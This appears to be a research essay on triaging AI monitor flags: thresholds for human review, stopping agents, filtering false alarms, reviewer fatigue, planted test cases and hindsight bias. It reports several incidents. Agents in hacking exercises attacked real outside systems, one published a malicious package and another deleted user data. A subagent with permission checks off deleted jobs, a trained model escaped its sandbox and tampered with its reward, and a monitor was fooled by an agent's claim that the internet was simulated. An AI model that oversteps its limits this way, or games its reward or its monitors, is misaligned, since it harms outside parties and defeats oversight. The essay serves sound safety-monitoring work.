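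These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes the harm and there is still time to prevent it. If reviewers recognize 70% of harmful trajectories and can prevent only 20% of the damage in those cases, the expected benefit falls to 14% of H, and the threshold rises to 1 in 14,000. A review is more useful against an unused back door than against a completed theft. The benefit can also be larger than a single averted harm, because a confirmed case helps the company look for similar ones and gives it a reason to change the model's training.

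The threshold applies to the least suspicious flag that people read, not to the average one. Suppose the example monitor catches nine harmful trajectories with 10,000 flags, and making it more sensitive would catch the tenth with another 200,000. Reading the extra flags would cost $10 million and avert $5 million of harm, so the company should not add them. This is true even though the average over all 210,000 flags would still look worthwhile, at one harmful trajectory in 21,000.

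### When people can read only 50

The same rule applies to the imaginary week. The summaries leave 4,950 transcripts unread, which contain about 0.9 harmful ones, or 1 in 5,500. Reading them would cost about $250,000 and avert $4.5 million of harm. The filter discards another 95,000 transcripts, which also contain about 0.9 harmful ones, or roughly 1 in 106,000. Reading those would cost $4.75 million, slightly more than the harm averted. So the company should read all 5,000 transcripts that pass the filter, which would take about 21 full-time people at ten minutes per transcript.

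The calculation shows that a limit of 50 needs a justification. A company might believe that the remaining transcripts are much less likely to be harmful, or that few people are qualified to judge them. Because the harm figures are invented, the calculation doesn't show that Anthropic reads too few transcripts.

If review capacity is fixed, reading one flag means leaving another unread, so the company should rank flags by expected harm (p × H) instead of by probability alone. A flag with a 20% chance of a $10,000 mishap has an expected harm of $2,000. A flag with a 0.1% chance of a $5 million disaster has an expected harm of $5,000, so reviewers should read it first, even though it is 200 times less likely to be right. If some records take much longer to read than others, the company should rank flags by expected harm per hour of review.

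A fixed limit on reviews works badly in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read them, and agents could cause more damage in the meantime. Grouping related flags would help. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reading each agent's trajectory separately could have taken staff 14 weeks at that rate, but a few trajectories might have been enough to reveal the attack.

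### Stopping an agent takes stronger evidence

Reading a record doesn't disturb the agent, while stopping it wrongly destroys useful work. Let W be the cost of a wrongful stop and d the share of the harm that would happen while someone reads. If the reviewer would recognize the harm and then prevent the rest, stopping first is better than reading first when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × W

The table uses H = $5 million and assumes that a wrongful stop costs $2,000.

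| What the agent might do during the review | Share of harm (d) | Stop first if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a copy that staff can restore | 0.1% | 29% |
| Send confidential data out in small pieces | 10% | 0.4% |
| Delete the only backup | 100% | 0.04% |

Even the lowest threshold in the table is 40 times the threshold for reading the record. If the company in the imaginary week stopped an agent for every first-stage flag, it would spend about $200 million to prevent at most $45 million of harm.

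OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a system that can alert the developer and, for some requests, also block the conversation from continuing. Whether it can block depends partly on a technical limit, since OpenAI can stop a conversation only if it can recognize the next request as a continuation. A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent disobeyed or the user broke a rule.

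OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation, which makes a mistaken stop more disruptive. The monitoring also runs alongside the agent, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the stop takes effect, and the stop doesn't undo it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

Stopping an agent is easier to justify in a test. Anthropic now runs its internal cyber evaluations with a classifier that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody depends on a single test run, and staff can rerun it, so W is small. An agent that has reached the real internet could do serious damage within minutes, so d may be large. For training, Anthropic had to modify its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If a stop means a lower reward, training can favor behavior that the classifier doesn't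 catch.

A temporary pause needs less evidence, but a person or a model then has to decide whether the agent can resume. If a company paused every agent flagged at the first stage until a person reviewed it, and people could review only 50 cases a week, most of the paused agents would never restart. A stronger model can do the second check within minutes and send only the doubtful cases to people.

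Even prompt human review may not stop an agent quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI run in which the monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Agreeing in advance on when a reviewer may pause an agent could probably have shortened the delay.

### Training a filter to recognize false alarms

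A company could also train software to recognize the false alarms its monitor keeps raising. Yan and colleagues tried this without labeling any alarms. For each of four combinations of monitor and benchmark, they started with 40 trajectories that were known to be safe and that the monitor had not flagged, plus a pool of unlabeled alarms. This method, called positive-unlabeled learning, uses known examples of one class (here, safe trajectories) to find more of them in an unlabeled mixture.

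Yan and colleagues shifted the known examples toward the boundary between flagged and unflagged trajectories to make them more like false alarms. They also reduced the penalty in training for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe. They then trained several models, taught a single model to reproduce the rankings those models agreed on, and adjusted the result using similarities between tasks. The output is a list of alarms with those most likely to be false at the top.

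The test had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The table shows how many false alarms each method placed at the top of its list. Some of these counts are averages over several training runs.

| Method | Top 27 alarms | Top 104 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own scores | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| A small language model judging each alarm again | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| Best earlier positive-unlabeled method | 17.0 | 53.3 |
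| The new method | 22.7 | 65.0 |

Picking 27 at random would have found about 12.7, and picking 104 would have found about 48.7, so the monitor's own scores were almost useless for this purpose. The new method did clearly better, and training it took under three minutes on one graphics processor once the monitor's internal features were available.

It would still be a weak filter. Discarding the top 104 alarms would remove 27% of the false alarms but also 14% of the genuine ones. The share of genuine alarms would rise from 53% to 57%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. In the imaginary week, the filter and summaries together need a ratio of about 1,900.

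A larger test with 4,054 alarms shows why automatic dismissal would be risky. The new method ranked the alarms by how likely they were to be false, and its top 5%, about 200 alarms, included 94 false ones, compared with 66 for the best earlier method. More than half of the alarms in the new method's top 5% were therefore genuine.

Yan and colleagues' method changes the order in which people review alarms, without discarding any or changing the monitor's decisions. Putting false alarms first helps reviewers close easy cases, but a team looking for a rare harmful plan would want to start with the alarms least likely to be false.

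About half the alarms in the main test were genuine, but in deployment nearly all may be false. If 1 alarm in 10,000 is genuine, a filter that dismisses alarms at random will be right about 99.99% of the time, so a company can't judge a filter by the share of its dismissals that are correct. The company has to plant harmful trajectories among the alarms and count how many the filter dismisses.

Filters that learn from reviewers' past decisions can also learn their mistakes. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one kind of sabotage a few times, the filter may start removing later cases before anyone sees them.

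### Waiting for a second flag

Requiring repeated signals can remove many false alarms. Suppose a model attacks in four separate runs, and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each attack. The monitor then has a 94% chance of raising at least one flag and a 69% chance of raising at least two. If it flags 1% of harmless runs independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in four harmless runs is 3.9%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.06%. Requiring two flags instead of one raises the likelihood ratio from about 24 to about 1,160.

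In practice, however, false alarms often repeat. An employee who tests the company's defenses every day may set off the monitor every day, so a second flag would add almost no evidence to the first. Flags from unrelated tasks are better evidence that something is wrong with the model itself.

The rule also gives up on any model that attacks only once. Anthropic expects Mythos Preview to attack several times if it ever attacks at all, because it would decide roughly independently at each opportunity and couldn't easily arrange to attack exactly once. If the expected number of attacks is m, spread over many opportunities, the chance of exactly one is

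m × e^(−m)

The probability of exactly one attack is largest at m = 1, where it is 37%. As Anthropic points out, even at that rate a model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

If the expected number of attacks, m, is 1, a model has a 37% chance of never attacking and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice. Among models that attack at all, 58% would therefore attack only once. At m = 3, 84% of those that attack would do so at least twice. The argument that a model that attacks will do so more than once therefore works for a model that attacks fairly often, but not for one that attacks very rarely. Anthropic also makes an exception for attacks in which the first success changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage further attempts.

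Repeated signals are more useful for deciding which cases people read first than for deciding which cases they read at all. A single sign that an agent has tried to copy its own model should go to a person immediately.

### Starting with the most dangerous access

Some agents can do much more damage than others because they can change training data, reach the model's weights or edit the monitoring software. Suppose 1% of the transcripts in the imaginary week come from such agents and contain half of the harmful cases. That would be five harmful cases in a million transcripts, which is 50 times the base rate in the traffic as a whole.

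At the same error rates, the monitors would flag about 1,000 of these transcripts, and 4.5 of those flags, or about 1 in 220, would be correct. Four full-time people could read all 1,000, so the company would not need a second filter, which could discard some of the harmful ones. It could then use the automated filters on the other 99% of traffic, which contains the remaining five harmful transcripts.

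OpenAI narrows its monitoring for developers in a similar way, concentrating on agents that access or transfer sensitive data or make destructive changes. Harmful acts also do the most damage in these cases, so both p and H may be higher.

The most powerful agents are not always the best monitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletions from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

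A company also has to update its list of high-risk agents while they work. An agent might begin with access to one harmless folder and find a password an hour later. An agent that never gains further access could still plant a flaw in a software library that a more powerful agent later uses.

### What random audits can find

Reading a few random unflagged transcripts is a natural way to check what the pipeline dismissed, but it seldom turns up rare harm. In the imaginary week, about 1 in 100 million unflagged transcripts is harmful. Someone who read 50 of these a week for a year, or 2,600 in total, would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of finding a harmful one.

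Random sampling is more likely to find a harmful transcript nearer the end of the pipeline. Reading fifty random transcripts a week from the 95,000 flags that the filter discarded would give a 2.4% chance of finding a harmful one within a year. Reading the same number from the 4,950 that pass the filter but wouldn't otherwise reach a person would give a 38% chance.

Random audits are better suited to common problems, such as a frequent innocent cause of false alarms or a type of task that the company forgot to monitor. Finding rare harm usually requires a sample so large that a model must read it, as in Anthropic's wider scan.

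## Keeping reviewers accurate when almost every flag is false

The calculations so far have treated a reviewer's recall as a fixed number, such as 70%. In practice, recall probably falls as the share of false flags rises, because people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays, and the tools appeared in either 50% or 1% of the pictures. Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, but let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

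In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the everyday work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study.

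| Experiment | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 30% (targets in 1% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (2%) |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

The rise in misses was not statistically reliable among people who could correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that those who couldn't had often noticed the tool but pressed "no tool" out of habit. Their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, so this explanation suits fast, repetitive work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments with harder searches, in which the chance to correct an answer doesn't remove the effect.

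Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists' clinic and the later session differed in more than the share of cancers. But all six radiologists in the later session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

The radiologists also raised false alarms on fewer normal mammograms in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), though the difference could be due to chance. The likelihood ratio of a radiologist's "abnormal" was therefore about the same in both settings, at 3.5 and 3.3. If the radiologists had only demanded stronger evidence in the clinic, the ratio there should have been noticeably higher. Chen and Howe interpret these data as a sign that rarity also made the radiologists worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

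*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The average increase in evidence demanded may be overstated, because smaller studies tended to report larger increases. Few experiments tested targets rarer than 1%.

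Demanding more evidence for a rare event is sensible up to a point, since Bayes' rule requires it. It becomes a mistake when missing the event would be far worse than taking a second look, as it is with a transcript that may show sabotage.

Some kinds of target can also be much rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who often sees agents leak passwords may still often miss the rare one that tampers with training data.

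Nobody appears to have measured the low-prevalence effect in people reading agent trajectories. Reading a transcript for ten minutes is very different from glancing at a picture, so the effect could be smaller or larger. Filtering should help, because it raises the proportion of transcripts people see that are harmful. In the imaginary week, 14% of the transcripts that reached people were harmful, though this would fall to 1.4% if harm were ten times rarer.

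If the effect is as large as it was for the radiologists, testing reviewers on an even mix of harmful and harmless transcripts overstates their recall in everyday work. Suppose reviewers have confirmed ten harmful trajectories. The company would estimate that they had missed 1.4 others if it used the 88% recall from the even mix, but 4.3 if it used the 70% from everyday work. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors also saw sabotage far more often than a company's reviewers would.

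### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a different problem, in which people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, because so many earlier ones were false. A reviewer with alarm fatigue may leave a flag unopened for days, while one affected by low prevalence opens it promptly, reads it and still misses the harm.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ordinary ward required no action. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had raised in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but nurses may also have been slower because they were busier.

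A company can check separately for alarm fatigue, by measuring how long flags wait before someone opens them, and for the low-prevalence effect, by measuring the share of known harmful transcripts that reviewers recognize after opening them.

### Correct flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Training environments are the tasks and scoring programs in which a model learns by trial and error. The flags came from automated monitors that checked these environments, rather than trajectories, to find any that a model could cheat in or couldn't solve honestly.

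By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

Rarity probably doesn't explain why reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, since flawed environments were common. A heavy workload seems more likely, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of wrong dismissals or their cause. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with the people who own the environments to make flags more precise.

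Wrongly dismissing a flag can have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's publicly available models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment used all 80 environments at once, so it doesn't show how much damage a few wrongly dismissed flags would do.

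### Planted cases and bursts

One way to counter the low-prevalence effect is to plant known targets so that targets are less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts, without more false alarms, when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T among 250 ordinary displays and showed the students where each planted T was.

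In another experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a version with both letters planted suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, without examining more of the display. If a company plants only password thefts, its reviewers may get better at finding those but not at finding subtle sabotage.

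The number of planted cases needed depends on the share of harmful cases that reviewers should see. If they read N real transcripts, h of them harmful, and the desired share is q, the company has to plant

x = (q × N − h) / (1 − q)

If reviewers read 50 transcripts a week and 0.7 are harmful on average, adding five planted harmful transcripts would raise the harmful share to about 10%. Raising it to 50% would take 49 planted transcripts, which would nearly double the reviewers' work.

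Another method is to give reviewers short bursts of frequent targets. Chen and Howe describe a baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 images, 2% of which had a target. Ten blocks of 40 extra images, half of them with targets, interrupted the search, and people learned after each extra image whether they had been right. They then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms. Later tests found that bursts also made professional baggage and cervical cancer screeners more willing to report a target, and improved their ability to recognize one. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so a monthly burst would probably help little.

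Outside the bursts, confirming each correctly closed false alarm could make reviewers miss more harmful plans. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Withholding feedback is also risky. In some tasks where people sort ambiguous cases, they broaden their definition of a target as it becomes rarer, so reviewers might begin to call ordinary carelessness sabotage.

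### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

Planted cases also measure reviewer recall. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted trajectories, their estimated recall is 70%, and the true figure is probably between 55% and 82%. At five planted cases a week across the whole team, collecting 50 takes ten weeks. Collecting 50 for each of ten reviewers would take almost two years, so planted cases are better for judging the review process than for ranking individuals.

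Airports have used this method for years. Software projects images of guns or explosives onto X-rays of real bags, then reveals to the screener that the threat was fake. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that every year from 2009 to 2014, some US airports didn't send in their results, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the screening, hadn't done a national analysis of the results it did have. It had also discovered that pass rates were probably overstated in one program of covert tests, in which people carry forbidden items through checkpoints.

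Unrealistic test cases can also distort the results. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that projected threats sometimes contain visible artifacts or appear in implausible places. Planted trajectories could have similar giveaways, such as invented file names or a writing style that no real agent uses. Reviewers who learn to spot these would score well on the test while missing real harm.

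Even a realistic planted case may be harder or easier to recognize than the real ones. Reviewers see a harmful trajectory only if a monitor and a filter have both kept it, so the ones they see may be more obvious than the average attack. If a company plants cases directly in the reviewers' queue, it should choose ones that have passed through those earlier stages. The result measures the reviewers' recall, not the recall of the whole pipeline.

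Planting many cases can also change the recall the company is trying to measure. If five a week make reviewers more alert, the measured recall applies only while the planting continues. Evans and colleagues planted theirs slowly because they wanted to observe normal work. A company should do the same if it wants to estimate recall under normal conditions. If it wants to keep reviewers alert, it should plant more cases and continue indefinitely.

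Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. The radiologists learned that a mammogram was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. A similar arrangement would let a reviewer escalate a planted trajectory without anyone shutting down a real agent.

### Second readers, written reasons and rechecks

If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful transcripts and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. If each also wrongly flags 20% of harmless transcripts, at least one will flag 36%, so the company needs a way to settle disagreements. One Australian breast-screening service sends disputed cases to a third radiologist.

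Two people's errors usually aren't independent, so when one person misses a rare target, the other often misses it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, neither searching in pairs nor being forced to answer more slowly helped people find more of the rare targets. According to Becker and colleagues, a second reader did help in other experiments.

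Chen and Howe compared planting targets with double reading at an equal workload. In one version, pairs of volunteers independently searched for a target that appeared in 4% of images. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. Planting led people to report more real targets but also more false ones. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell the two apart and didn't recommend a clinical trial. Their volunteers were not radiologists, and each version had only 13 or 14 initial readers, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

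Asking reviewers to write down why they dismissed a flag adds little work, but none of these experiments tested it. A useful reason names something another person can check, such as the record authorizing a security test, rather than just saying "looks fine." Specific reasons would also let a company reopen every case dismissed on the same grounds if those grounds turn out to be wrong. Busy reviewers might paste the same sentence each time, though.

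Dismissed flags are worth rechecking mainly because they are much more likely to be harmful than unflagged transcripts. In the imaginary week, people read 50 transcripts, of which 7.2 were harmful, and confirmed five. The 45 they dismissed therefore contained about 2.2 harmful ones, or 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in 100 million among unflagged transcripts. Reading all 45 again would take less than eight hours. A second reviewer with 70% recall and independent errors would find about 1.5 more harmful transcripts a week. If harm were ten times rarer, about 1 in 230 dismissed transcripts would be harmful, and rechecking them would still be far more productive than reading unflagged ones.

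The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict. Mixing in some transcripts that the first reviewer escalated would also help. Without them, the second reviewer would know that a colleague had already judged every case harmless, and would expect to find nothing.

### Do AI reviewers have the same problems?

A language model that reads each transcript in a new session can't become tired of earlier false alarms, because it has no record of them. It also isn't subject to mind wandering, which may be a considerable advantage. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most missed rare targets to such lapses of attention.

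A model could still require too much evidence to confirm a flag if its instructions state that nearly all flags are false, or if its training examples are almost entirely harmless. The same could happen if it reads hundreds of transcripts in one session, because its earlier dismissals stay in its context. It is an open question whether any of this lowers recall on agent trajectories.

If the reviewer and the first monitor are the same model, they may make the same mistakes. A false excuse from the agent that lowered the monitor's confidence in a flag may lead the reviewer to dismiss the flag entirely. Using a different model as the reviewer may help.

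A company can give the same planted cases to people and to an AI reviewer, then count how many both miss. Suppose people miss 30 of 100 and the AI misses 20. If their errors are independent, about six cases should get past both. If people miss all 20 cases that the AI misses, they catch nothing that the AI doesn't, while the AI catches ten cases that people miss.

The company could use the same planted cases to test whether rarity affects human or AI reviewers. It would put 50 harmful transcripts in a set of 100 and then in a set of 5,000, and compare recall. At ten minutes per transcript, the larger set would take people more than 800 hours, but an AI reviewer could read it in an afternoon.

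## Judging a missed warning after an incident

When an agent causes serious damage, investigators review its trajectory and the records of the preceding weeks, and they nearly always find warnings. Whether the company should have acted on those warnings depends partly on how many harmless trajectories contained the same ones, which the records of the incident can't show.

### Failing to "connect the dots"

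After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics accused US intelligence agencies of failing to "connect the dots". *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official inquiry's report, lists ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Most involve al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar, the two hijackers whose names the government already had. Another involves Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the FBI arrested in August 2001 after a Minnesota flight school became suspicious of him. The last is that nobody linked these three men to that summer's many reports of a coming attack.

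The commission wrote that the plotters were flexible and resourceful, so nobody can know whether any step or series of steps would have defeated them, even though these facts look like an outline of the plot when placed side by side.

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. Five weeks earlier, his father had told the US embassy in Nigeria that his son might have fallen in with extremists in Yemen. Other intelligence suggested that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identified 14 points of failure, including that the State Department hadn't revoked Abdulmutallab's visa and that a CIA search for his name was too narrow to find the key reports. The government had set up the National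 Counterterrorism Center after 2001 to bring such information together, but the center hadn't done so in this case.

The center's director, Michael Leiter, told Congress in January 2010 that the center added more than 350 people a day to the terrorist watchlist, nearly all on stronger evidence than it had about Abdulmutallab. If analysts had ranked people by the evidence against them, Abdulmutallab would have ranked low. The committee's criticism is stronger where it concerns reports that analysts could have combined, but they would first have had to find the right reports.

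### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She used "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. The government had many signals of an attack on Pearl Harbor, but it also had evidence for attacks on other targets. Wohlstetter concluded that an excess of noise, rather than a lack of signals, caused the surprise.

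In September 1941, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, this request looked like preparation for bombing, but at the time it was one of many requests for information about ships, some of them about other ports such as Manila.

False alarms also made people doubt good evidence. About an hour before the attack, an American destroyer reported that it had fired on a submarine near the harbor entrance. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, waited for confirmation because there had been so many false reports of submarines.

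An investigation of one disaster can't establish a warning's likelihood ratio, because it shows only that the warning was present in a harmful case. Investigators also have to search harmless cases to find out how often the warning appears in them.

The number of possible connections makes this worse. Among n reports there are

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs, so an analyst with 1,000 reports has 499,500 pairs to consider. After an attack, everyone can see which pair belonged together. The puzzle's numbered dots leave out this difficulty, because every dot in the puzzle belongs to the picture.

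### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgment

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In one experiment, people read a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then used its facts to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group didn't know how the war had ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had happened, so three of them received false information.

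| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate by people told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Being told that an outcome had happened raised people's estimates of its probability by 15 to 23 percentage points, whether or not it had really happened. It also changed which facts they considered relevant. This is a problem for anyone reading a trajectory after an incident, because knowing the outcome affects which steps look like signals.

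In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but they still gave it too high a probability. In a third, people overestimated how well others who didn't know the outcome would have predicted it. An investigator who says "they should have seen it" is making the same kind of estimate.

These experiments probably don't show how large the bias is for rare harm, because none of the four outcomes was rare. The increases in the table multiply the odds by about 2 to 2.6. If the true odds of harm after a flag were 1 to 1,111, as in the million-trajectory example, a factor of 2.6 would raise them only to about 1 to 430. The bias may be larger for rare events. Someone who calls such a flag an obvious warning may also be committing the base-rate fallacy.

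### Can people correct for it?

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In *Perceived Informativeness of Facts* (1977), Fischhoff found that neither describing the bias to people nor urging them to work harder removed it.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias in a legal setting in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. When participants were asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, 24% said it should. Others learned that the city hadn't taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Telling a third group to guard against hindsight, as a judge might tell a jury, made almost no difference.

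Asking people to consider other outcomes works better. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who wrote down a reason why each diagnosis might be correct showed considerably less hindsight bias. Someone reviewing an agent's trajectory could write down how the same steps might have ended harmlessly, for instance in an authorized security test.

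Asking reviewers for too many alternative outcomes can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways things might have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias. They found the task hard and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable. One or two plausible alternatives are therefore better than a long list. Using reviewers who don't know the outcome is more reliable.

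### When someone had recognized the lead

Hindsight bias helps explain why a warning that nobody noticed looks obvious later, but it is no excuse for someone who noticed a specific warning at the time, understood what it might mean and mishandled it.

In January 2000, the CIA was following al-Mihdhar and knew that he had a visa to enter the United States. It didn't put him on the watchlist or make sure the FBI knew about the visa. Adding a name to the list took little effort, so leaving him off would have been wrong even if he had turned out to be harmless.

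A useful test of how a lead was handled is whether the decision would have been wrong regardless of what happened next. If it seems wrong only because of the outcome, hindsight may be distorting the judgment.

A July 2001 memo from an FBI agent in Phoenix is harder to judge. The agent suggested that bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools and proposed that the FBI look into the schools. Following up would have meant examining many innocent students. To judge headquarters fairly, one would need to know how many similar suggestions it received and how much work each would have taken.

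### What happened in Anthropic's four incidents

The four incidents at Anthropic all began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text, the "flag" (unrelated to a monitor's flag). The instructions wrongly told the agents that they had no internet access, and didn't specify which systems they could attack. The runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

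Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the agent described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 searched for more systems belonging to the fictional company in its exercise and found a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

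An internal research model tried to enter several outsiders' systems and got into one, but stopped when it realized the systems were real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times in all, but the command to abort the task didn't work because of another misconfiguration. After failing to reach the target by other means, it broke into an outsider's machine.

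Monitoring missed these incidents primarily because its coverage was incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

### Would the monitors have caught them?

Anthropic then tested several monitors on the first three incidents, including auto mode, the cyber classifiers that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking, and the offline monitor that reads Anthropic's internal transcripts.

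| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | flagged about 1% of actions | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | flagged after the model noted the harm |

Anthropic concluded that the classifiers would have blocked all three incidents and that auto mode would have blocked two. The offline monitor would have flagged two but probably missed the one involving Mythos 5. New monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment also caught the behavior reliably.

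Anthropic gave no false-positive rate with any of these results. It said only that it doesn't use the cyber classifiers or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because of their "high flag rate". Nobody can tell how much a monitor's success means without knowing how often it flags honest runs of the same kind.

The cyber classifiers, for example, reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agent had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would presumably react to every exercise with similar instructions, so their likelihood ratio among such exercises would be 1. If they flagged all 141,006 evaluation runs in Anthropic's first search, one flag in 23,500 would be correct, which is the base rate. Anthropic also scored the agents' actions without the instructions, but the classifiers still flagged many turns from before the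 agents reached the internet, when the agents were doing what the exercise asked.

Auto mode provides better evidence, since it blocked most of what two of the agents did. gu-log reported that it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, it would have wrongly blocked about eight of the roughly 1,900 actions in the Mythos 5 run, but it blocked more than 1,200. The relevant comparison, though, is with an honest agent in a hacking exercise, which also attacks machines all day. Anthropic thinks auto mode blocked so little of the internal model's run because the run looked like a regular exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. That instruction prevents false alarms in honest exercises, but it may also have caused this miss.

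### A monitor that believed the agent

The offline monitor relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated, so it treated the attack as permitted. It flagged only about 1% of the actions. An earlier version of the monitor flagged about the same share of ordinary internal traffic, so a reviewer would have had little reason to single out this run.

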